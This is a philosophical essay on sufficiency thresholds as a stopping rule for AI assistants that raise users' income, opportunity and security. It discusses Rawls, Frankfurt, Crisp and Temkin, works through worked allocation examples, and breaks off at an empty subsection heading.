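# Sufficiency Thresholds as a Stopping Rule for AI That Benefits People Through Their Means

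## Benefiting people through their means, and the idea of stopping at enough

Means-based beneficence is the idea that an AI system should benefit people by increasing their all-purpose means, which are things useful for almost any plan of life, such as income, opportunity and security, and should let them choose their own ends. A sufficiency version adds a stopping rule. The system tries to secure enough of these means for each user, and stops trying to get a user more once they reach the threshold, the level that counts as enough. Most of the relevant philosophy comes from sufficientarianism, a family of views that hold that what matters in distribution, solely or especially, is that each person has enough. Sufficientarians developed these views in debates about what institutions owe people in areas such as poverty relief, health care and education.

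A designer might start from means because an AI built to raise incomes, unlike one built to promote flourishing, doesn't need an account of what flourishing is. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of AI ethics guidelines, found that they often mention beneficence, the promotion of good, but rarely define it. Of those that did, some named flourishing or happiness as the good to promote, while others named economic prosperity or creating socioeconomic opportunities.

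The system could instead try to learn what each user wants, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains why that is hard. Many sets of goals fit the same observed behaviour. People also want things that harm them, and someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little. A designer can try to correct for this by asking what users would want if they were rational and informed, but then the system no longer works from observation alone. The paper finds less disagreement about the core elements of well-being. Most accounts include health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Several of these are means as well as ends, and means-based beneficence can be read as relying on this agreement.

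Engineers have reached a similar position for practical reasons. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people act against their stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change their preferences. It proposes training an assistant to increase the influence a person's actions have on the environment, a quantity researchers call empowerment, instead of inferring what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. The team used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of code was in programs people had written. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch whose estimated probability stayed above a cutoff, then leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time.

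That cutoff limits the length of each suggestion but not the total help a programmer gets, so it isn't a sufficiency threshold. The assistant offers its next suggestion however capable or well supplied the programmer already is. Empowerment is also more abstract than income or security, since it measures what a person can bring about rather than what a person has. These systems therefore closely resemble means-based beneficence but lack the stopping rule.

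The best-known defence of the assumption that more is better comes from political philosophy. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) calls all-purpose means "primary goods". The chief ones that a society distributes are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and Rawls later adds self-respect. (Security as a separate item comes from lists of well-being such as the one above.) Rawls imagines people who must choose their society's principles without knowing their own conception of the good. They know only that they have some plan of life. To rank the options, they assume that they would prefer more primary goods to less, because more will help with most plans. Some may later discover that they do not want more, for religious or other reasons, but Rawls answers that nobody forces them to accept the extra goods.

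An AI that does not know what makes its user's life good is in a comparable position and can use the same reasoning, though Rawls did not apply it this way. His principles govern the basic structure of a society, and he warns against confusing them with principles for individuals. The freedom to decline is also harder to guarantee with an AI. Suppose an assistant negotiates a higher salary for its user and the new contract brings longer hours. The user cannot get their old hours back just by returning the extra income. When extra means are hard to refuse, ignorance of a person's ends no longer gives a clear reason to accumulate means for them. Harry Frankfurt, whose 1987 essay is the usual starting point of sufficientarianism, criticised the assumption more directly.

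Giving people more options can leave them worse off, even when adding the options uses no resources. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an AI objective around people's power to reach many possible goals, without any beliefs about which goals they actually have. They measure this power in bits, so someone who can reliably attain any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, or three bits for eight goals. But people choose imperfectly, and they make more mistakes when they have more options. In the paper's model, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ measures how accurately the person chooses and $\zeta$ how much the designer values reliability. With $\beta = 3$ and their suggested $\zeta = 2$, that is about 19. The system should stop there because more options would make this user worse off, whereas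 a sufficiency rule stops the system even when the next unit would still do the user some good.

Rawls also faces the objection that a theory should measure the satisfaction people get from their means rather than the means themselves. He replies that his theory, justice as fairness, "does not look behind the use" people make of their rights and opportunities. He thinks people can agree on a public measure of the things everyone normally needs, but not on a measure of happiness. Scoring an AI on its users' income and security has the same advantage, since the users can check the scores. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter standard, based on the capability approach, which looks at what people are really able to do and be. It counts filling a gap in someone's capabilities as assistance only if this enables them to pursue projects that add to their real freedom or well-being. A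 rise in income that a user has no way to use would improve the AI's score without meeting this standard, so a purely means-based score can overstate how much good an AI has done.

Maximizing means for every user at once raises a further worry, because some means are positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much of them others have. If every job applicant has an assistant that improves applications without limit, the applicants may all spend more effort and end up ranked in the same order as before. Rawls's choosers, as he describes them, do not face this problem, because they want as high an "absolute score" as possible and do not care about their lead over others. But even a single maximizing assistant can reduce other people's means. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in simulated grid worlds to maximize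 one user's empowerment, and compared the effect on a bystander with that of a reference assistant. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated environments. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. They did not simulate many such assistants competing, so it is still an inference that the assistants would race and cancel out each other's gains. Stopping at enough would end the race only if the thresholds did not rise as other people gained.

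### The four parts of the rule

A sufficiency rule is more than a number. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, separates the level of a threshold, the value of reaching it, and the principles for allocating benefits above and below it. For an AI system, it is convenient to divide the instruction itself into four parts:

1. A metric, the good in which the system measures having enough. It could be money, welfare, capability, or several goods scored separately.
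2. A threshold on that metric. It can be absolute, like the calories a person needs to survive, or relative, like a fraction of the median income.
3. A rule for people below the threshold. With several people below it, the system might help the worst off first, or bring as many as possible up to the line.
4. A rule for people above the threshold. In the version at issue, the system stops trying to increase their means.

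A designer can change one part and keep the others. Two systems with the same poverty line may therefore treat the same poor person differently, because one counts how many people cross the line and the other measures how far below it people fall. The remaining element in Timmer's account is the value of reaching the threshold, which justifies the rule. A government might secure basic needs because doing so keeps society stable, or because people who can meet their needs can live minimally decent lives. The choice matters to a designer because a threshold set for social stability could be well below one set for a decent life.

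Philosophers usually describe the third and fourth parts through two theses, which Paula Casal distinguished in 2007. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that once people have enough, no further principle of distribution, such as equality or priority, applies to them. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, notes that writers on both sides of the debate define sufficientarianism by the positive thesis together with either the negative thesis or a weaker alternative, the shift thesis. The shift thesis is that once people have enough, the strength of our reasons to benefit them further changes, without those reasons necessarily ending.

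The negative thesis is weaker than a stopping rule. Under it, neither equality nor priority gives a reason to favour one well-off person over another, but making a well-off person better off could still be good. A designer who accepts both theses therefore needs a further argument for telling the system to stop.

Three rival views do without a threshold at the level of basic principle:

- Egalitarianism judges a change in the distribution by whether it makes people's shares more or less equal.
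- Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, at every level.
- Utilitarianism aims at the greatest total of well-being, whoever receives it.

### One user or many

An AI system might follow a sufficiency rule in two different settings. An assistant working for a single user must decide when to stop. A system serving many people from a limited budget must also decide whom to help first.

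Sufficientarianism, a theory of distributive justice, was developed for the second. Its standard cases involve many claimants and too little to go round, such as a hospital that cannot perform every life-saving operation. Only one of the works discussed so far tries to formalize it for algorithms, and it too deals with many claimants and limited resources.

 

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), a paper on algorithmic fairness, states the sufficientarian criterion as $u_i > t$ for every equally deserving individual $i$ in a population, where $u_i$ is that person's utility and $t$ is the threshold. Since real systems rarely achieve this, the paper also measures the share of people above $t$, and it warns that a world where 95 percent reach the threshold can still contain structural injustice. When an AI helps a single user, the population is one person, so the share is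 either zero or 100 percent and there is nobody to compare the user with.

Some arguments therefore change when they are applied to one person instead of many. A public fund may have reason to stop paying a comfortable person because it can redirect the money to someone in need, for whom it would do more. A personal assistant that stops working for its comfortable user does not thereby help anyone else, so the case for stopping needs other grounds, such as how little the extra means would add to the user's life or how acquiring them would affect other people. The experiments by Yang and colleagues, which include bystanders, show that effects on others can matter even when an assistant has only one user. The positive thesis applies more easily to a single person, since an assistant can attend to its user's lack of security before adding to an income that is already ample.

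Heitzig and Potham use one measure for an individual's power and another for a population's. The population measure rises as the sum of $2^{-\xi I}$ over all people falls, where $I$ is a person's power in bits and $\xi$ sets the aversion to inequality. With $\xi = 1$, a person's first bit reduces the sum by 0.5, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. Because these gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, the objective behaves much like prioritarianism, and an AI that followed it would always have some reason to give even the most powerful person a little more power.

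### A running example

Ada, Bruno and Celia are three invented users, each scored from 0 to 100 on income, opportunity and security. The thresholds are 50 for income, 40 for opportunity and 60 for security, and a score at or above the threshold counts as enough.

| User | Income (threshold 50) | Opportunity (threshold 40) | Security (threshold 60) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ada | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Bruno | 48 | 55 | 65 |
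| Celia | 90 | 80 | 85 |

Ada has too little of every good, Celia has enough of every good, and Bruno is two points short on income. Bruno's average score is 56 and the average threshold is 50, so a system that merged the three goods into one equally weighted index would classify him as having enough. With a separate threshold for each good, he does not have enough, because his surplus security cannot make up for his missing income.

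If each of them has a personal assistant, Celia's has already reached its stopping point. Bruno's stops after raising his income by two more points, and Ada's still has to raise all three goods. Maximizing assistants would keep going for all three users.

Suppose a single system serves them all and has ten points to hand out. It could add all ten to Ada's opportunity, which would bring her up to one of her three thresholds. Or it could add two to Bruno's income, giving him enough of everything, and the other eight to Ada's opportunity, which would then be at 38, leaving her still short on every good.

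## Why enough matters: Frankfurt on contentment and Crisp on compassion

Celia, in the example above, has enough of everything, and her personal assistant has stopped. More income would presumably still do her some good, so the designer needs a reason for stopping. Harry Frankfurt, in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), and Roger Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), both held that something changes once a person has enough, but they gave different accounts of what changes. Neither was writing about AI, so applying their views to Celia and her assistant goes beyond what they said.

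### Enough as a standard

Frankfurt argued against economic egalitarianism, the view that it is desirable for everyone to have the same amount of money. He proposed instead what he called the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that the morally important thing is for each person to have enough. He thought egalitarians misread their own reaction to poverty. When the life of a very poor person disturbs them, he argued, they are reacting to how little that person has, not to how much more someone else has. The gap between the rich and the upper middle class doesn't usually trouble egalitarians, even though it can also be large.

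Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, calls most of Frankfurt's critique an attack on a straw man, because egalitarians readily grant that inequality of money as such is not what matters. Rondel (2016), in *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*, likewise finds almost nobody who holds the view that Frankfurt rejects. They are probably right, but a stopping rule depends on Frankfurt's account of what having enough is, not on whether his attack succeeds.

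Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean that a person has met a standard, not that more would be bad. A driver has enough petrol in this sense if the car can complete the journey, and a fuller tank would do no harm. A cook who says there is enough salt in the soup usually means something different, that more would spoil it.

For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with having no more than they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be. They have enough if they do not, or cannot reasonably, blame whatever distresses them on having too little money. A grieving widower can therefore be miserable and still have enough money. But someone who can barely get by does not have enough, because people are not generally content to live that way.

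Contented people, as Frankfurt describes them, lack an active interest in getting more. They may know that a larger income would improve their lives, and might accept one, but they don't resent their circumstances or go out of their way to change them. A contented user may well say yes if an assistant asks whether they would like a higher salary, so the assistant would have to find out whether they care enough to try to get one.

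Frankfurt compares this with love. People do not ordinarily criticise a man who happily loves a worthy woman just because he might have done better. Mulligan (2015), in *On Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal"*, endorses the comparison and adds evidence that refusing to settle is bad for people. Studies have found that perfectionists die younger and are more vulnerable to depression. But those studies concern a personality trait, and a person can want a bigger salary without being a perfectionist. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that love attaches to a particular person, whereas one dollar is as good as another, so it isn't obvious that settling for a partner is much like settling for an income.

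Frankfurt denies that each extra dollar always brings less satisfaction than the last, so his argument does not rest on diminishing returns. Some goods, such as certain kinds of music, give little satisfaction until a person has had repeated exposure to them. Saving can work the same way, because the dollar that completes the price of something can bring far more satisfaction than any dollar saved before it. A contented person's next thousand dollars might therefore do them a great deal of good, but they still have enough because they aren't interested in pursuing it. An assistant could not overturn that reason just by finding something its user would enjoy buying, though the reason does depend heavily on what the user happens to care about.

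### Whose contentment counts

Critics of Frankfurt usually object to that dependence. Rondel describes a hugely successful entrepreneur who still hungers for more and so, by this standard, does not yet have enough. He also borrows a case from the political theorist Robert Goodin, about a sharecropper deep in debt who is satisfied because he has not realised that wages are higher up north. The sharecropper would seem to have enough. New Rambler Review's *Why Equality Matters* makes the same objection to *On Inequality*, Frankfurt's short 2015 restatement of his argument. It argues that contentment adapts to deprivation, and that advertising or great wealth can keep people from being content with what is plainly enough. According to the review, Frankfurt doubts that this is a serious problem, because if someone wants less than they otherwise might, then less is enough for them. The reviewer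 replies that contentment is so malleable that it makes a poor goal for distributive justice.

The 1987 definition partly solves this problem, because it also covers people for whom it would be *reasonable* to be content. The entrepreneur may then have enough, however restless she is. The sharecropper is a harder case, since he is already content. To say that he lacks enough, Frankfurt would have to require that contentment itself be reasonable, which is how Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, reads him. That reading seems better, but an assistant that decides whether its user's contentment is reasonable is judging what the user ought to want, which means-based beneficence was meant to avoid. More modestly, the assistant could tell the sharecropper about the wages up north. If he is still content once he knows, the assistant has much less reason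 to doubt him.

Another reason Frankfurt preferred contentment to comparison was that he thought people lose sight of what they care about when they keep checking what others have. Rondel objects that this is a claim about how individuals should live and doesn't show how to design just institutions. The objection is much weaker for a personal assistant, because the assistant is helping one individual. It still applies to a system that divides a budget among thousands of people, which is much more like an institution.

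### The appendix on primary goods

In an appendix to the 1987 essay, Frankfurt discussed Rawls's assumption that it is rational to prefer more primary goods to less. He argued that how much of a means it makes sense to want depends on what it is for. Someone who wants ever more primary goods, without a purpose that limits how much, is treating a means as an end.

Frankfurt also argued that extra means have drawbacks. They take attention, can make their owner anxious, and bring decisions that a person with less would not face. A second house, for example, needs insurance and repairs, which take time the owner could have spent on whatever they wanted the money for.

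As the previous section explained, Rawls's answer is that nobody is compelled to accept more. Frankfurt replies that the freedom to refuse does not remove all the burdens he has just listed, because considering an offer and deciding whether to take it already uses attention. Even if refusing were effortless, that would show only that an offer of more does no harm, not that a rational person has any reason to want more.

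Frankfurt's argument works best for people who know what they want. Someone planning a quiet retirement can work out roughly what it will cost and see that ten times as much would serve no further purpose. Rawls's choosers can't make that estimate because they don't know whether they will want a quiet retirement or an expensive scientific career. They can therefore want a larger share as insurance without treating a means as an end.

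Unlike Rawls's choosers, an AI that doesn't know its user's aims can ask about them. Once Celia has told her assistant what she is saving for, ignorance of her aims no longer justifies adding to her means without limit. She may still change her mind, which is a reason for a reserve of some definite size.

### Surviving and being content

Chung's criticism concerns cases where there isn't enough for everyone. Frankfurt had suggested that in a shortage one might maximize the number of people who have enough, and his example was a resource that people need to stay alive. Chung points out that the threshold for staying alive is different from the threshold for being content, and that Frankfurt's doctrine is about contentment.

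He supposes that ten people share 40 units. Each needs five units to survive. To be content, three of them need 6 units, two need 7, and the others need 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The way to make the most people content is to supply the six who need least, since

$$6+6+6+7+7+8=40.$$

The other four people die. Five units each would have kept eight people alive, but none of them would have been content, so that outcome scores zero under a rule that counts only contented people. Under this rule, two people die who could have been saved, because the units that would have kept them alive are used to make the six survivors comfortable.

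Chung considers two repairs. The philosopher Robert Huseby sets a lower threshold at survival and an upper one at contentment, and gives people below the upper threshold absolute priority over those above it. This saves the eight, but it can waste resources. Suppose one person already has the 7 units they need to be content, another has nothing and needs 5 to live, and one unit is left. Under Huseby's rule, the unit goes to the second person, who dies anyway. The other repair is to forbid any distribution that lets more people die than necessary. Chung accepts that this works, but an egalitarian could add the same clause, and then the example is no longer a reason to prefer sufficiency to equality.

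His other case comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A family has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. In the city, the disabled child would get better treatment and schooling and be less miserable, though still not happy, while the healthy child would find life disagreeable. In the suburbs, the healthy child would thrive, but the disabled child would go without the better treatment and schooling. Nagel thinks the family should choose the city, even though the healthy child has more to gain from the suburbs. Frankfurt agrees that the disabled child's need is more urgent, and says this is because that child does not have enough. But by Chung's count, neither child would be contented in the city, and one would be in the suburbs. He argues that to favour the city, Frankfurt must give weight to a benefit that lifts nobody over a threshold, simply because its recipient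 is worse off. That would make Frankfurt's doctrine nearly the same as prioritarianism. Chung calls this embarrassing because Frankfurt had set out to defeat egalitarianism, and Chung regards prioritarianism as a form of it.

The arithmetic is right, and it counts heavily against any rule based only on how many people are content. It is less clear whether Frankfurt held such a rule. He presented it as one response to scarcity, and found it especially compelling when having enough coincides with escaping some catastrophe, which it does not in Chung's version. The final charge also seems too strong. Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, whatever others have, so Frankfurt could give priority to the worse off and still deny that equality matters in itself. But he would then need to explain why that priority should ever end.

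### Crisp's two cases

Crisp tries to explain it. He begins with absolute priority for the worst-off person, but rejects it because it would have us give a chocolate to one person in serious pain instead of relieving 1,000 others whose pain is almost as bad. A more sensible version, which he calls the weighted priority view, also counts the size of a benefit and the number of people who receive it. Crisp tests this view with numbers that stand for people's welfare. Raising someone from level 1 to level 2 has a moral weight of 100, from 2 to 3 a weight of 99, and so on down to a weight of 1 for the step from 100 to 101, the highest level anyone can reach. A step up from level $n$ has a weight of $101-n$.

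Suppose there are 10 people at level 1 and 15,000 at level 98. One option, Pain Relief, raises each of the 10 to level 51. The other, Chocolates, gives each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, which raises them to level 99.

$$\text{Pain Relief: } 10\times(100+99+\dots+51)=10\times 3{,}775=37{,}750$$

$$\text{Chocolates: } 15{,}000\times 3=45{,}000$$

The chocolates have the greater weighted value, and with these weights they would for any group of 12,584 or more. Steeper weights would only raise the number needed. As long as a small benefit to a well-off person counts for something, enough such benefits will outweigh the relief of terrible suffering.

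One way to block this is to give the number of people less weight the better off they are. Crisp uses his Beverly Hills case to argue that this goes wrong in the opposite direction. Ten people, the Rich, are at level 80, and 10,000 others, the Super-rich, are at 90. Fine wine can go to only one group, and it would raise everyone in that group by two levels. For the Rich the wine is worth $10\times(21+20)=410$. (Crisp prints 390 because he starts one step too high on his own scale, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) For the Super-rich it would ordinarily be worth $10{,}000\times(11+10)=210{,}000$. Crisp imagines a discount on numbers strong enough to push that total below the figure for the Rich. The wine then goes to 10 people instead of 10,000 who are also very well off, which he finds somewhat absurd.

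Crisp draws the much stronger conclusion from the case that priority disappears altogether above a certain level. Even with equal numbers and equal benefits, he says, there would be no reason to favour the Rich. The case of 10 against 10,000 does not establish this, because ordinary weighted priority already gives the wine to the Super-rich, by about 500 to one, and gives the wrong answer only after someone adds the discount. Only the version with equal numbers tests priority itself, and there Crisp relies on intuition alone. The table compares weighted priority with the view he goes on to propose, assuming that the threshold lies between 51 and 80 and that only total welfare counts above it.

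| Case | Weighted priority | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people from 1 to 51, or 15,000 from 98 to 99 | Chocolates, 45,000 to 37,750 | Pain relief, by absolute priority |
| 10 people from 80 to 82, or 10,000 from 90 to 92 | Super-rich, 210,000 to 410 | Super-rich, 20,000 to 20 |
| 10 people from 80 to 82, or 10 from 90 to 92 | Rich, 410 to 210 | No difference, 20 to 20 |

### The compassionate spectator

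Crisp argues for a threshold using Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who imagines being in the position of everyone affected and favours nobody. If the spectator's only virtues are impartiality and benevolence, equal benefits count equally and the result is utilitarianism. Crisp adds compassion, which makes the spectator care more about people the worse off they are. He claims that compassion, unlike benevolence, no longer applies once a person has enough welfare to live a sufficiently good life.

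The resulting compassion principle has three clauses:

- Benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it.
- Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is.
- Above the threshold, and for trivial benefits below it, nobody has priority.

Crisp sees that the principle can be demanding. If the threshold is 25, the principle implies that raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. He accepts this because he thinks there is a special case for helping the person who is badly off.

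Another of Crisp's cases weakens his argument more than he allows. One person is at level 1, in a torture chamber, and several thousand are at level 20 with migraines, all below the threshold. Rescue would raise the one person to 20, and a cure would raise each of the others to 21. If numbers count, curing enough migraines seems to outweigh ending the torture, which is the same problem as in the chocolates case. Crisp answers that the principle leaves the weights open, so we can give the size of the benefit enough weight to favor the rescue. But the weighted priority view also counts size, so a prioritarian could make the same adjustment in the earlier case, where each badly off person gains 50 levels and each well-off person gains one. If the adjustment works for Crisp, it also works for the prioritarian, which leaves the Beverly Hills case as the main support for having a threshold.

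Crisp also asks whether to judge people by their whole lives or by how they are doing now, and decides that compassion must consider both. In one example, a person who has had an excellent life, at level 100 overall, is now dying in pain at level 5. Crisp would buy her pain relief before making a slight, lasting improvement to the life of someone at 30. But he would give a spare cinema ticket to someone who is always at 10 rather than to someone who is usually at 100 but has a bad headache today. An assistant that checked only Celia's long-run scores would treat her as having enough throughout the painful illness.

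### Temkin's objections

Temkin suspects that Crisp's Beverly Hills example persuades people for the wrong reason. Crisp's numbers measure welfare, so the Rich in his example really are worse off than the Super-rich. But Beverly Hills brings to mind film stars, one making $20 million a picture and another $1 million, and a reader may well assume that they are equally well off because both have far more money than they need. If they were equally well off, everyone, including egalitarians, would agree that there is no reason to favour the poorer one.

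In his reply, *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), Crisp concedes that the labels can mislead but insists that he had said the numbers stood for welfare. He had, but the intuition is still much weaker once one remembers that ten people's lives are going less well than the others'. For an AI that measures income, the relevant case is the supposed misreading, in which the numbers stand for money. If two users have so much money that more would not improve either life, an assistant has no reason to pursue more for either of them. A utilitarian would agree, however, so this doesn't specifically support a welfare threshold.

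Temkin also considers the rest of the world, where millions of children die every year from preventable causes. He would prefer that neither group got the wine, even if the resources could not go to the children, because he thinks it unfair that some people struggle to survive while others, no more deserving, pile up luxuries. Crisp answers that there are no such children in his example. Beverly Hills is a complete world, in which a god might be choosing where to rain down cases of wine. This is a fair defence of the thought experiment, and it also rebuts Temkin's suggestion that some measures of inequality would not favour either group because both are far above the real world's median. But it limits what anyone can infer about an assistant in the real world, where some people are always below the threshold.

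Temkin offers a better test, using his two daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way. Andrea finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, while Becky walks more often, looks just as carefully and never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill while out with them, he would hide it under his foot until Andrea had passed and let Becky find it. He feels no compassion for Becky, whose life lacks nothing important, but he would still favour her because it is unfair that she does worse through no fault of her own.

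Crisp agrees that Becky should find the money, but his reason is that it would be a new experience for her and she would enjoy it more than Andrea would enjoy yet another windfall. This reply mostly changes the case instead of answering it. If the sisters would enjoy the money equally, Crisp has to say that it makes no difference who finds it, and many people will still want it to be Becky.

Crisp's counterattack is more effective. Suppose Andrea is bound to reach the bill first, and all Temkin can do is kick it into a fast-flowing stream. That would keep the sisters' fortunes closer together but benefit nobody. On Temkin's view there is some reason to do it, while Crisp thinks there is none. The case does count against valuing equality for its own sake, but not against prioritarianism, since prioritarians would give Becky the bill if they could and would have no reason to destroy it. It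 therefore doesn't show that priority ends at a threshold, which Crisp needs to show.

Crisp's reply also weakens the role of compassion. Temkin imagines John, who is miserable in one version because of his own foolish, fully informed choice and in another because a tree limb fell on him. Temkin argues that a compassionate person would want to help in both versions but would feel a stronger pull in the second, so fairness must explain part of the response. Crisp replies that he never meant ordinary compassion. His spectator has a "theorized" form of it that follows people's just claims, and John may have a weaker claim when he is responsible for his plight. But the original article had offered compassion as a non-arbitrary reason for putting a threshold where it is. If the spectator's compassion simply follows the claims of justice, it can't be used to set the threshold unless one already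 knows where those claims end.

### Losing interest and losing priority

Even if Crisp is right that priority ends at some threshold, little follows for Celia's assistant. On his view, only the *special* weight of a badly off person's interests ends there. He says that the spectator would still want, out of ordinary benevolence, to give a painkiller to someone far above the threshold who has a severe headache. He calls utilitarianism "one plausible view" of what should happen above the threshold generally, and adds that his argument about compassion implies nothing about it either way.

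If utilitarianism applies above the threshold, an assistant that serves only Celia would never stop while it could still improve her life, because nobody else's claims come before hers and each further gain in her welfare counts in full. A system that also served Ada and Bruno would attend to them first, then return to Celia once it could do them no more non-trivial good. Either system might stop raising Celia's income if the extra money did nothing for her, but so would any system that maximized welfare. Crisp's view therefore determines whom an AI should favour but supplies no stopping rule. A designer who wants one must reject the utilitarian option on other grounds.

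Frankfurt's reason applies to Celia even if she is alone in the world. If she has no active interest in more money, an assistant that acts for her has no reason to go looking for it. But AI assistants introduce a complication that he had no cause to consider in 1987. His contented person may be glad of more if it requires little sacrifice, but getting more usually takes effort they would rather spend elsewhere. An assistant can make that effort for them. It could negotiate Celia's raise overnight, invest the proceeds and deal with the paperwork, sparing her much of the attention, anxiety and deciding warned about in the appendix.

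As those costs shrink, the case for refusing her the money weakens. Frankfurt's point about treating a means as an end would still count against an assistant that piled up income for no purpose of hers. That supports a default of leaving her income alone unless she asks for more, but not a prohibition on increasing it. *On Inequality* comes closer to supporting a prohibition, since Frankfurt there wants to reduce excessive affluence as well as poverty, and calls "economic gluttony" a ridiculous and disgusting spectacle. But that treats enough as more like a limit, and the objection to exceeding it is no longer about whether the rich person is content.

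The default also has to depend on Celia's aims and circumstances, not her score. The income threshold in the example is 50 for everyone, but Frankfurt's standard varies from person to person. If Celia, with a score of 90, decides to found a school and reasonably finds that her money falls short, then by his standard she doesn't have enough, and her assistant should resume its work.

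## Whom to help first while some people lack enough

Celia's personal assistant can stop because it has nobody else to serve. A system that also serves Ada and Bruno must divide a limited budget, and as long as anyone is below a threshold, it needs a rule about whom to help first. Philosophers and economists worked out such rules for societies, not AI systems.

### Ten people and forty units

In Frankfurt's example of a shortage, ten people each need five units of a food or medicine to live, and only forty units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die. If eight people get five units each, those eight live, but the other two get nothing. Frankfurt took this as a reason to maximize the number of people who have enough.

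Frankfurt then imagined one extra unit, making forty-one. He disagreed with the seemingly obvious choice of giving it to one of the two people who have nothing, because that person needs five units and one won't save them. With some medicines, such a small dose could be worse than none.

Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s score and $t$ the threshold. The main rules are:

- Under the headcount rule, the system maximizes the number of people who have enough, $H=\#\{i : x_i\ge t\}$.
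- Under the shortfall rule, it minimizes the total amount by which people fall short, $S=\sum_i \max(0,\,t-x_i)$.
- Under a weighted priority rule, it maximizes $W=\sum_i\left[w\min(x_i,t)+\max(0,\,x_i-t)\right]$, where a point below the threshold is worth $w$ points above it, and $w$ is greater than 1. Lexical priority is more extreme, since no number of points above the threshold is then worth a single point below it.

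A designer can adapt the shortfall and priority rules to favour the people furthest below the threshold. For example, if the rule squares each shortfall before adding them up, a one-point gain counts for more when it goes to someone 50 points short than to someone 2 points short.

In Frankfurt's example, forty units are divided among ten people who each need five to survive. Equal shares leave nobody with enough, while his allocation gives eight people enough. But the total shortfall is 10 units either way, since ten people lack one unit each or two people lack five each. The shortfall rule therefore treats ten deaths and two deaths as equally bad. If shortfalls are squared, equal shares score better, with a total of 10 against 50. The mistake is to measure units instead of survival. Four units do a patient no more good than none, so a metric of survival would give both the same score, and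 every rule would then favour saving eight. A system that scores people on their means can make the same mistake whenever a small amount of a good is useless, such as a third of the deposit on a flat.

### Ten points for Ada, Bruno and Celia

Ada has three shortfalls, of 30, 10 and 25 points, which total 65. Bruno has one, of 2 points. The table compares three ways of handing out ten points. It gives a point of each good equal weight and squares each person's total shortfall.

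| Use of the ten points | People with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten to Ada | 1 | 57 | 3,029 |
| Two to Bruno, eight to Ada | 2 | 57 | 3,249 |
| Two to Bruno, eight to Celia | 2 | 65 | 4,225 |

Under the headcount rule, Bruno comes first, and it makes no difference whether Ada or Celia gets the other eight points, because they can't bring Ada up to all three thresholds. The shortfall rule excludes giving them to Celia but doesn't favor either of the other two options. If the shortfalls are squared, Ada gets everything. She would get the next 63 points before Bruno got any, although two points would give him enough.

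### What the headcount rule assumes

Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, worked out exactly what a person must accept to accept the headcount rule. They measure well-being from 0 to 1 and look for rankings of distributions that satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Monotonicity: making some people better off and nobody worse off never makes a distribution worse.
- Separability: if a person is equally well off in two distributions, it doesn't matter to the ranking what that shared level is.
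- Prioritarian threshold: there is some level, above 0 and below 1, such that having everyone exactly at it is better than having one person below it and all the others at any equal level, however high.
- Absolute individual improvement: if one distribution is better than another, raising one person in it to the maximum can't make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other.

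They prove that a ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is a headcount ranking for some threshold. The axioms imply impartiality between people. They also imply the negative thesis, since all distributions in which everyone has enough are equally good under such a ranking.

Absolute individual improvement is harsher than it first appears. Suppose two people are at 0.6 and 0.5 in distribution A, and at 0.2 and 0.8 in distribution B. A has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0, and with a threshold of 0.5 it also has the higher headcount. Now suppose the first person rises to 1 in A and to 0.9 in B. A utilitarian would switch to B, which now has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.5, because the first person loses only 0.1 by the switch and the second gains 0.3. The axiom forbids the switch. The headcount rule now ranks A and B equally, since everyone has enough in both.

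The rule also conflicts with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the giver doesn't end up below the recipient. Alcantud and colleagues give a case where the threshold is 1/2, one person is at 5/8 and another is at 0. Moving 1/4 from the first person to the second leaves them at 3/8 and 1/4, so the headcount of people with enough falls from one to zero.

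A second theorem replaces monotonicity and absolute individual improvement with a liberal principle of noninterference. Under this principle, if one person gains in both of the distributions being compared, or loses in both, and nobody else is affected, society should not reverse its ranking to that person's disadvantage. The theorem links the headcount rule to Mill's harm principle, a connection philosophers had mostly overlooked. But noninterference conflicts with the principle that any change benefiting everyone is an improvement, unless a single person dictates the ranking. Adding a tie-breaker to the headcount rule can't remove that conflict.

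### Between headcount and shortfall

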